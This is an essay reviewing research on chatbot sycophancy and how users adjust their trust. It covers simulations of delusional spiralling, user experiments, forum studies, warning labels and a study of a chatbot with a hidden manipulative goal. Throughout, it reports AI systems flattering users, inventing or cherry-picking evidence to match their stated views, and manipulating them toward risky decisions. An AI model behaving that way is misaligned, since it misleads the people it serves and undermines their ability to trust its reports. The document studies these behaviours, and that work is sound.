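If she ignored the flatterer altogether, she would lose those objections. Out of 100 plans like this one, the flatterer would object to about nine, and eight of those would be bad. It would approve the other 32 of the 40 bad plans, so she would still need another way to catch them.

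The rule works only if objections depend on the quality of the plan. Suppose she gets tired of praise and tells the chatbot to be ruthless. If it now objects to 90% of good plans and 95% of bad ones, an objection should lower her estimate only from 60% to 59%. If she says she has gone off the stall and the chatbot lists reasons to drop the idea, it is still agreeing with her. She should keep heeding disagreement with the view she expressed.

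In practice, she also has to work out which kind of adviser she has. Suppose she starts by thinking a chatbot is equally likely to be honest or flattering, and it approves five of her plans in a row. If she thinks each plan had a 60% chance of being good, the probability that it is a flatterer rises to 87%. But if she is certain that all five were good, that probability rises only to 60%, because an honest adviser would probably have approved them too. People who are sure of their own ideas have less reason to suspect an adviser who agrees with them.

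### A user who suspects sycophancy

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who make this kind of inference perfectly. By delusional spiralling they mean becoming more and more confident in a false belief while talking to a chatbot. Their simulated conversations concern a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round has four steps:

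1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply reports either one truthfully, at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if that means making it up.
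4. The user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The simulated user began 50% sure of the wrong answer, and each conversation lasted 100 rounds. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps and simulated 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

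The first case is a naive user, who assumes that every reply is impartial. She hardly ever spiralled with an impartial chatbot, but did so significantly more often when even 10% of the replies were sycophantic. When all the replies were sycophantic, she spiralled in half of the conversations. Those replies contained no information about the world, and she became certain of whichever opinion she had voiced first.

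The informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how it would choose sycophantic replies, but not how often it gives them. She starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After each reply, she revises her beliefs about the chatbot and about vaccines together, much as the owner did with her five plans. On average, her estimate of the chatbot's sycophancy rose with the true rate. Her belief on the main question stayed close to 50% when the chatbot was very sycophantic, and moved towards the truth when it was mostly impartial.

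The informed user spiralled much less often than the naive one at every rate of sycophancy. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the danger fell because she could quickly tell that the chatbot was being sycophantic. Occasional flattery was harder for her to handle because the chatbot also gave her useful evidence.

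Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that could choose which facts to report but couldn't invent any. This restriction protected the naive user somewhat but put the informed user at greater risk, probably because selected facts left weaker statistical evidence for her to detect than invented ones did.

Someone can know an adviser's strategy and still be misled by it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result from economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without further evidence, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows exactly how the test works and applies the standard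 correctly, but still convicts 30 innocent people.

For the informed user, though, the remaining risk is small. If vaccines are in fact safe, and she starts at even odds with the right model of the chatbot, her odds on the false answer will average 1 to 1 across all the ways the conversation might go. Being 99% sure of that answer means odds of 99 to 1, so she can reach that point in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy she considered possible. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because her model of the chatbot is wrong. Chandra and colleagues point out that even small increases matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

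Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how robust real people could be. That is true of someone who wants to learn from the chatbot. Someone who ignored every reply would never spiral, but would also learn nothing from it, which is the drawback of disuse. Real people who listen are likely to fare worse than the informed user. The researchers cite two men whose transcripts show that they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

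Some evidence suggests that real conversations contain this feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs from people who had expressed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot didn't influence the user. These logs can't show how common such spirals are, or whether suspicion would have stopped them.

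### True examples, chosen to please

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, then tests it on people. In the model, a user with a hypothesis asks a chatbot for more data. A sycophantic chatbot draws examples as if the hypothesis were true, instead of from the world as it is, as an unbiased one would, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence.

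If h is any hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew before and d₁ is the chatbot's example, then averaging over the hypotheses users might hold and the examples they might get gives

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

On average, users believe each hypothesis as strongly after the conversation as before it, so as a group they get no closer to the truth. But a user who keeps getting examples that fit the same hypothesis becomes surer of it, even if they have no wish to be right and no tendency to look for confirmation.

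The experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, in which people see the sequence 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind it. Here the rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers going up in twos. If the chatbot offers 8-10-12, that sequence fits both rules.

How much 8-10-12 should count depends on how the chatbot chose it. If the numbers run from 1 to 20, there are 1,000 ordered ways to pick three even numbers, allowing repeats, and only eight go up in twos. Someone who thinks the chatbot picks at random from all the sequences that fit the rule should see 8-10-12 as strong evidence for the narrower rule, because it multiplies the odds of that rule by 125. If the chatbot picked 8-10-12 to match the person's guess, the sequence shouldn't change the odds.

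Batista and Griffiths had 557 people solve the puzzle with GPT-5.1 over three rounds. In each round, people gave their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot chose its sequences differently for different groups.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
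| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Those who saw random sequences found it five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot, but most still got it wrong, so their loss of confidence was largely justified. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise people's thinking but not how to choose sequences, 11.8% found the rule.

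Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences wasn't significant (p = 0.14). In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, which may have distorted the average changes in confidence. The task was also abstract and took about five minutes, so people had little reason to defend their guesses.

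The researchers didn't report whether anyone suspected the chatbot of choosing examples to suit them. This would have been hard to notice, since 8-10-12 is a correct example and contains no compliment. The four reasons the street might recover could mislead the café owner in the same way, even if all were true. She would learn more by asking about the street before revealing what she hoped to hear.

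### Reactions to machines that err

Research on older automation suggests that people rarely adjust their trust as neatly as these models would. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly lead people to underuse automation. These alarms often occur because designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on 1% of days, and an alarm catches 95% of faults but also goes off on 5% of normal days. Only about 16% of its alarms will be real, and operators will learn to ignore it.

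A flattering chatbot has the opposite weakness. If the owner treats its disapproval as an alarm for bad plans, the alarm goes off for only 2% of good plans but fails to go off for 80% of bad ones. She should trust the chatbot when it disapproves and be wary when it doesn't. Someone who has learned from oversensitive car alarms and smoke detectors to ignore unreliable machines would be wrong to ignore the chatbot's disapproval.

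Besides calibration and trust in separate functions, Lee and See discuss resolution, which is how far trust changes when a machine's capability changes. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time about spreadsheets and 55% of the time about business prospects, but the owner's trust drops only from 7 to 6 out of 10, her trust has poor resolution. They also discuss temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next.

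A flattering chatbot can become less reliable within a conversation, as soon as the user reveals which answer she would like. This makes temporal specificity, or how closely trust follows changes in reliability over time, matter a lot. If she only lowered her trust in everything the chatbot does, her trust wouldn't reflect this change.

Visible errors often cause this kind of general drop in trust. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students initially considered an automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. The explanation restored trust and reliance even when these were unwarranted. Telling users why chatbots flatter might therefore reassure some of them too much.

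*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence and reports five studies with 2,367 people in total. Participants forecast how well business students would do, or where US states would rank by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. The person was the participant in four of the studies and someone else in the other. Before choosing, participants had seen results from the model, the person, both or neither.

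The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on students and 90% to 97% larger on airlines. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% had seen the model do better.

People also judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that wasn't significant.

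The largest study, of 1,036 people forecasting airline passengers, shows how trust can become more realistic in one way and less so in another.

| Belief | Saw no results | Saw both sets of results | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the model would rank perfectly, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States they would rank perfectly, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
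| Their own average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

People who had seen both sets of results were more realistic about how likely perfection was, but they overestimated the model's typical error by more. On average, they still expected the model to beat them on both measures. Even so, among people who thought the model was more likely to be perfect than they were, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. A questionnaire on trust in the model could have shown an improvement or a decline, depending on the question, even though people's decisions got worse.

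The café owner should likewise consider what would replace a flattering chatbot before she gives it up. But she can use the chatbot for some things and not others, whereas most participants had to rely entirely on the model or entirely on themselves for every paid forecast.

### How well the finding has held up

The effect was stronger in some studies than in others. Dietvorst and colleagues ran their largest study as a replication because some similar studies done before the first airline study had given weaker results. People who had seen the model win were significantly less likely to choose it in the larger replication (p = 0.002), but not in the first airline study (p = 0.11).

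*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This challenges the idea that people generally dislike advice from machines, but it doesn't contradict the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, who studied how people treat a machine's advice after seeing it make a mistake. The two findings can both be true if people start with high trust in machines and lose it quickly.

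Dietvorst has since revised the explanation. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, his later research with Soaham Bharti suggests that people may be taking risks in the hope of exceptional accuracy, rather than avoiding algorithms as such. Someone might prefer their own erratic judgement to a steadier model's because theirs seems more likely to be exactly right.

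People also neglect advice from other humans. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave people an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another human, and people often neglected both. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) still describes mixed findings, with people averse to machines in some settings and appreciative of them in others, so the loss of trust after a visible error is better established than any general attitude to machines.

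### Who overcorrects

People who expect machines to be perfect have more trust to lose when one makes a mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that algorithm aversion may arise because people want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for mistakes. The people who expected the airline model to rank 30 states perfectly certainly had unrealistic hopes. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that such hopes couldn't fully explain their results, because people turned away from the model even when they thought it was more likely than they were to be perfect.

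*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2022 review in which older people and women tended to be more averse to algorithms, while people with more education tended to be more accepting. Experts in a subject are often more averse as well. Their knowledge might help them catch a chatbot agreeing with a mistake, but it might also lead them to reject good advice afterwards. These findings cover many kinds of algorithms, and people who accept algorithms more readily don't necessarily judge them better.

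The evidence that Lee and See review suggests that people with a high propensity to trust, meaning a general readiness to trust others, are not especially easy to flatter. They are no more gullible than people with a low propensity to trust, and scores on this trait are unrelated to measures of intellect. In one study, high scorers were better at predicting whether other people would prove trustworthy.

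Lee and See report a similar result for automation from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who used a questionnaire to measure complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation. When the machine's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs more research.

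They also note that a person's general readiness to trust matters most at the start, when the situation is ambiguous, and less as the person gains experience. With a chatbot, that early period could last months, because a user may have no clear evidence of how good its opinions are.

For flattery, how much a person's trust changes in response to evidence may be a more useful trait to measure than propensity to trust. Several studies in Lee and See's review found that some people's trust changed a lot as a machine's capability changed, while other people's barely changed. Two users could have the same propensity to trust and both start out trusting a chatbot's praise at 8 out of 10, but only one might lower her rating after catching it flattering her. None of this research tested flattery, so it can't show which kind of person would keep listening to the chatbot's criticism after noticing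 the flattery.

### Why flattery isn't an ordinary error

A bad forecast is usually unwelcome, and relying on one could cost Dietvorst's participants money. Flattery is pleasant at the time, so people may have one less reason to turn away from a faulty machine. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a mathematical model that builds on work like that of Chandra and colleagues and includes the user's love of flattery as one of the forces on belief. In this model, sycophantic feedback above a critical level strengthens the user's existing view, and opinion can flip between two opposed interpretations, one of them delusional. The effect of flattery is an assumption built into the model, so the model can't confirm that flattery affects real people this way.

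Flattery also depends on what the user has said, which removes the main benefit of a second opinion. Suppose the owner is right about 75% of yes-or-no questions. If an independent adviser is equally accurate and agrees with her, the chance that they are both right is

(0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 90%.

If a person is right 75% of the time, an adviser that repeats her opinion is also right 75% of the time, but its agreement shouldn't make her any more confident. She could check its record, find it as accurate as an honest adviser's, and still be wrong to feel reassured when it agrees with her. A statistical model that misjudges airline traffic doesn't create this problem, because its errors are unrelated to its user's beliefs.

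But this dependence makes flattery easier to detect than random error, at least in principle. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the informed user could spot a very sycophantic chatbot because its replies followed her own messages. A chatbot that often made things up at random was harder for her to detect, because she seldom had access to the truth. Real users can check whether replies follow their views by describing their plan as someone else's and seeing whether the reply changes.

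Flattery also often goes undiscovered. Dietvorst's participants saw the correct answer after each practice forecast, but the café owner may never find out whether the chatbot was right. If it talks her into the second branch and the branch fails, she can blame the weather or the rent. She will probably never know what she missed if it agrees that she should turn down a good site. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see, which would make misuse more likely than disuse while the flattery stays hidden.

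*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of users' online discussions, describes someone who realised only afterwards that ChatGPT had been sycophantic and that following its advice could have escalated an imaginary conflict. When another user asked for help dismissing an employee, ChatGPT portrayed the employee as a villain. The user noticed because this didn't match their own neutral view of the situation. Someone already angry with the employee might have thought the same reply was fair.

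Discovering flattery could damage people's trust in a chatbot more than discovering a simple mistake would. Lee and See describe three bases for trust in a machine: performance is how well it works, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers made it, including whether anyone has a motive to deceive. An arithmetic error mainly affects beliefs about performance. Flattery can make a user doubt all three, because the makers of a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear may seem to care more about keeping customers than informing them. If she concludes that the company designed it to deceive her, she may stop trusting its arithmetic and criticism as well as its praise.

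The idea that flattery damages trust more than a plain mistake does is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by letting some users catch a chatbot making a mistake and others catch it flattering them. If the prediction is right, those who caught the flattery should then rely on the chatbot less than the others do, even for tasks such as arithmetic, where neither fault had made it less accurate.

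## What users do after noticing or being warned of flattery

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Kazi Noshin and two colleagues categorized what Reddit users wrote about noticing chatbot flattery and responding to it. They searched the forum r/ChatGPT for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. People who post there differ from typical users because they care enough about ChatGPT to discuss it with strangers. They have probably also had more practice spotting flattery, since they see one another's examples.

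### How forum users catch flattery

Many forum users recognized flattery by stock phrases, such as replies that opened with "Perfect" or "Excellent" whatever the question. Others tested for it. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately suggested weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them. Some gave Claude or Gemini the same prompt, or looked for the answer in a book. Others noticed that ChatGPT reversed its position when they rephrased the question.

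Suggesting bad ideas on purpose is probably the most informative of these tests, because it shows how readily the chatbot approves bad plans. The café owner could propose a third branch on a street with no passers-by and see whether the chatbot endorses it.

A second chatbot is a weaker check because it probably flatters people too. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The café owner therefore learns more if two chatbots disagree about her plan than if both like it, which should reassure her only slightly.

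### What they do next

About 8% of the discussions were about custom prompts or settings to reduce flattery. Some people told ChatGPT to challenge their faulty reasoning or asked it what they were overlooking. Others tried to hide which answer they wanted.

One user warned that if you tell ChatGPT you felt ill after eating a banana and had read about reactions, it will lean towards telling you never to eat bananas again. The user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead. That question is more neutral, but it leaves out the illness, which a competent adviser would want to know about. Likewise, the café owner should leave out her hopes for the second branch but include her sales figures.

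Some people didn't change the settings but learned to skip the compliments. One said that their eyes now jumped to where the content started. Skipping saves time and would help the café owner ignore the word "brilliant", but it wouldn't protect her from the one-sided reasons that follow.

Others left ChatGPT. The person with the startup switched to Grok, a rival chatbot, and liked that it called an offensive joke rude. But a chatbot can object to a joke and still approve a bad business plan, so the joke was a poor test of whether Grok would give a founder good advice. Another user stopped talking to AI about personal matters or asking it for recommendations. Some of those who withdrew like this kept using it for practical tasks, which is closer to well-calibrated trust if the chatbot does those tasks well.

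At least one user seems to have overcorrected. ChatGPT's flattery had made them sure that a project would succeed, and when they realised they had been flattered, they lost all motivation and quit. Discovering the flattery should only have returned them to their earlier view of the project, but they may have forgotten what it was.

Other users welcomed the validation, especially people dealing with trauma, poor mental health or loneliness. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy and 9.5% expressed negative feelings. These estimates are rough because they come from counting words on a list, so a complaint that ChatGPT calls every idea "perfect" could count as positive.

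Many forum users thought ChatGPT flattered them because OpenAI had made it agreeable to keep them using it. A few blamed training on human ratings, and some blamed users for rewarding or inviting agreement. The participants who met the robot Pepper paid little attention to the company behind it, so blatant flattery may make people think about motives more than a biased recommendation like Pepper's does. Or forum users may just be more suspicious than most people.

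The researchers didn't test whether a participant's theory predicted what they did next, or measure personality or AI literacy. They didn't check the advice that people kept or rejected. The study can therefore show the range of reactions to flattery, but not whose trust ended up more accurate.

### More validation, then less trust

Yu and Rau tested how trust changes as flattery increases. They prepared replies to people's conflicts at five levels of validation, which they called critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Affirmative replies gave polite, limited support. Sycophantic replies praised users and took their side, and hyper-sycophantic replies glorified their views. In the study, 501 people rated replies to personal conflicts and 502 rated replies to conflicts at work.

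Ratings of sycophancy rose with the level of validation, with an especially large jump from affirmative to sycophantic replies. Trust and ratings of competence were both higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, but fell when the replies became sycophantic.

The effect on trust was much smaller than the effect on perceived sycophancy. The test statistics allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in each rating the level of validation accounted for, after allowing for other factors:

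Perceived sycophancy: (4 × 749.0) / (4 × 749.0 + 9,009) ≈ 25%

Trust: (4 × 61.3) / (4 × 61.3 + 9,009) ≈ 3%

Readers saw large differences in flattery but adjusted their trust only a little. Trust fell most clearly in conflicts about work and tasks, and the fall seemed milder in some conflicts about relationships. In personal relationship conflicts, the most flattering replies seemed warmer than the merely sycophantic ones.

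Yu and Rau also gave 20 real conflicts to ten current models and had models rate the replies. The replies were more sycophantic in personal conflicts than in work ones. Chatbots may therefore flatter people most in the type of conflict where flattery damages trust least.

Readers preferred a balanced adviser to a gushing one, so the rise and fall in their trust is consistent with good calibration. But the researchers didn't establish who was right in each conflict, so replies that completely backed the user may sometimes have been correct. Readers also trusted critical replies less than neutral ones, though some of the criticism may have been deserved.

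The top two levels added praise as well as agreement, so the results don't show how readers would react to complete agreement in a neutral tone. Sun and Wang found that agreement made a chatbot with a neutral tone seem more authentic, so trust might not fall in that case. Yu and Rau don't report whether any traits made readers better at noticing the flattery or more likely to lower their trust.

### Following advice without believing it

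An early experiment found a larger loss of trust. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in, and had them give a first answer and then a final answer to each. Half had the standard version of ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Everyone had to consult their chatbot on the first question, but using it was optional on the other two.

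Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. Self-reported trust in language models rose in the first group and fell in the second, although the fall was less than one point out of five on every item.

Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among people who used the sycophantic version, trust fell significantly if they learned the answers (p = 0.0016) but not if they didn't (p = 0.26). So some of the loss may have been an ordinary reaction to the machine's mistakes. But each of these subgroups had only about 25 people, too few to establish that learning the answers made the difference.

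Some people's comments suggest that they noticed the flattery without being told the correct answers. In the subgroup that never learned those answers, 16 people used and followed the sycophantic chatbot on all three questions. Fifteen of the 16 said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

These people distrusted the chatbot but still gave the answers it endorsed, which were their own first answers. Someone who ignored the reply and kept their first answer would look the same as someone who trusted it completely. Similarly, if the café owner signed the lease after a flattering reply, we couldn't tell from her signature whether the chatbot had persuaded her or she had already made up her mind.

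The loss of trust also seems to have been fairly specific to the sycophantic version, rather than extending to chatbots in general. Most people who used that version said they would continue to use language models. Thirty-eight per cent said they would do so under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT or without a prompt that told the model to consider their beliefs.

Lower trust was reasonable here, because a chatbot that repeats people's guesses doesn't help them answer factual questions. But Carro doesn't report separately how participants treated the chatbot's correct and incorrect replies, so the experiment can't show whether they became more discerning. It also doesn't show whether prior experience with chatbots affected the result, although participants answered questions about that experience.

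Carro acknowledges that the flattery was highly exaggerated. Carro also excluded another 70 people because they didn't follow the instructions or because the sycophantic chatbot malfunctioned and put accuracy first. Milder and less consistent flattery would probably reduce users' trust less.

### Whether people discount agreement

People can also allow for flattery without reporting less trust. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this in people's decisions. About 62% of their ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's initial leaning, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, 77% of its arguments supported the user's leaning, and it brought choices only 0.03 standard deviations closer, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

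They suggest that users expect a certain amount of sycophancy and correct for it. Suppose the café owner has learned that chatbots usually give her about six arguments in favour of a plan and four against. If she gets six and four for the second branch, she treats the verdict as neutral. If she gets eight and two, she concludes that the plan must be unusually good, but the chatbot may just have been more sycophantic than usual.

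This explanation fits the results, but Conlon and Schwardmann inferred it from a mathematical model. They didn't measure whether people thought the chatbot was sycophantic or how much they tried to correct for it. People's views might also have converged because the chatbot gave them facts they didn't have, and conversations with more facts did show more convergence. The researchers found no sign that opposing arguments carried extra weight, so the novelty of those arguments is a less likely explanation.

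The experiment also gives some evidence that people don't overcorrect for flattery. The more sycophantic chatbot left people with opposing leanings further apart than the ordinary one did, whereas overcorrection should have brought them closer together. Only 10.4% of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted overcorrection, although 82.3% wrongly expected even the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

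People rated the more sycophantic chatbot only slightly lower than the ordinary one. On a five-point scale, they found it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, but this difference was not statistically significant. By comparison, they rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, so the choice of model affected this rating more than the extra flattery did.

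On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people's choices more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. On average, people were therefore better off using this sycophantic adviser than refusing to use it. But this doesn't show whether they accepted its good advice and rejected its bad advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann examined personal differences in how people used AI. Weekly users' choices converged more, but the researchers didn't measure whether these users also discounted more. People who used AI for personal decisions or for work didn't converge significantly more than those who didn't.

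### A warning above the chat

Telling people about flattery might help those who wouldn't notice it themselves, and some lawmakers have considered requiring warning labels on chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested labels with 2,610 people. Each talked to a version of GPT-4o, set up like the approving one in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, about a conflict from their own life.

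One group saw no banner, and the other three each saw a different one above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest said that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second said that it was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third repeated this warning and added that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. The table shows, in standard deviations, how people who saw the other two banners differed from those who saw no banner.

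| Outcome | Warned of flattery | Warned of flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

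These effects are small. If trust follows a bell curve, a reduction of 0.18 means that the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot's morals less than about 57% of the people who saw no label did.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the warnings affected the chatbot's influence. The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. For feeling in the right, the 95% intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 with the first warning and 0.20 with the second, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. For willingness to make amends, the interval for the longer warning includes improvements of at most 0.09, which rules out a worthwhile benefit from that warning.

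In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people felt more in the right with an approving chatbot than with a disapproving one, by about 0.63 standard deviations. Even the most favourable figure, a reduction of 0.20, would remove only about a third of that difference.

### Why the warnings may have failed

One of the researchers' three possible explanations is that a warning may change people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while the chatbot's influence works through feelings such as being understood. Consistent with this, people who saw the warnings felt as understood, validated and cared for as those who didn't. This would resemble Chan and Sengupta's finding that people who had seen through a shop's flattering advertisement still felt warmly towards the shop.

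The second explanation is that people don't feel a general warning applies to them, because they readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The café owner could read the banner, think of a friend who believes everything ChatGPT tells him, and carry on as before.

Finally, the warning may give people a false sense that they understand how the chatbot works, which could make them rely on it more. This is the least convincing explanation. If it were the main one, we might expect people who saw the warnings to feel more in the right than those who didn't, but they felt slightly less so. The researchers cite the Estonian lesson on ChatGPT in support, but students who read that lesson accepted less of ChatGPT's advice.

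The content of the replies may also have mattered more than the researchers' list suggests. A chatbot that treats someone's behaviour as reasonable for eight turns can give them many reasons to agree, and a banner warning that it is taking their side doesn't supply what the other person would have said.

People were right to trust this chatbot less, because it had instructions to approve of what they had done. Well-calibrated trust should also have led them to give its verdict less weight, but there is no reliable sign that they did. The pattern isn't disuse either, because they were only slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again.

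Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would have damaged trust in an honest one just as much. Showing the same banners above a chatbot that gave balanced advice would test this. The researchers recorded participants' demographics and familiarity with AI but don't report whether the warnings worked better for some people than for others.

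According to the warning-label paper, Marvel and Ju (2026) found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels didn't reduce sycophantic AI's capacity to make people overconfident in political discussions. This is consistent with the results on personal conflicts, but overconfidence measures the AI's influence on people, not whether their trust became more accurate.

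### Warnings about particular replies

More specific warnings have worked better against manipulation, which is a different problem from flattery. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The chatbot could use any of 17 tactics, including flattery.

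After the third reply, 238 of these people saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. People could click on the reply to see the phrase involved, how the tactic might work on them and what hidden goal it might serve.

People rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which the chatbot tried to raise their rating. Ratings rose by 15.3 points among people who saw no warnings and by 3.3 points, or 78% less, among those who did. People who saw the warnings also thought the chatbot was less ethical, reliable and capable, and were less inclined to act on its advice.

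The tags may have worked because they gave people something specific to reject. In an earlier pilot, one person said the tags clarified a feeling "that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". But the chatbot was promoting claims that people already tended to doubt. A flatterer usually supports what people already believe or hope, so a tag may do less to change their minds.

Accurate tags would also be hard to provide in practice. Smith and colleagues took their tags from the chatbot's record of which tactic it planned to use. They had tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, but its labels barely agreed with the human judges' labels (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11). The judges agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49).

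Even with the warnings, people often didn't resist the chatbot. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from people who could see the warnings, including messages sent before the first warning appeared. About 40% showed no resistance, 28% argued with the advice itself and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal (r = 0.28). Those who argued with the advice tended to move less far, but challenging the chatbot's motives had no clear link to which way people moved.

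These correlations don't show which response works best, because people who are hard to persuade may argue more. Still, the café owner might do better to ask why the two cafés closed than to accuse the chatbot of flattering her.

### Distrust that spreads to other AI

Smith and colleagues also asked people about AI assistants in general, before the conversation and again after revealing the chatbot's hidden goal. The table shows average agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale.

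| Statement about AI assistants | No warnings: before and after | Warnings: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26, 5.04 | 5.22, 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60, 4.54 | 4.61, 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03, 4.52 | 4.83, 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking it | 3.29, 2.99 | 3.47, 3.07 |

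All the falls were significant except the one for the statement about users' best interests among people who saw no warnings. That was also the only statement where the warnings significantly changed the size of the fall.

Using one bad chatbot seems to have slightly reduced people's trust in other chatbots. Their belief in AI assistants' honesty fell more than their belief in assistants' competence, which makes sense because the chatbot they used was capable but dishonest. Their reduced willingness to act on advice without checking it may also be an improvement. Expecting less useful advice from other assistants is harder to justify, because this chatbot's hidden goal is little evidence of how well they do their jobs.

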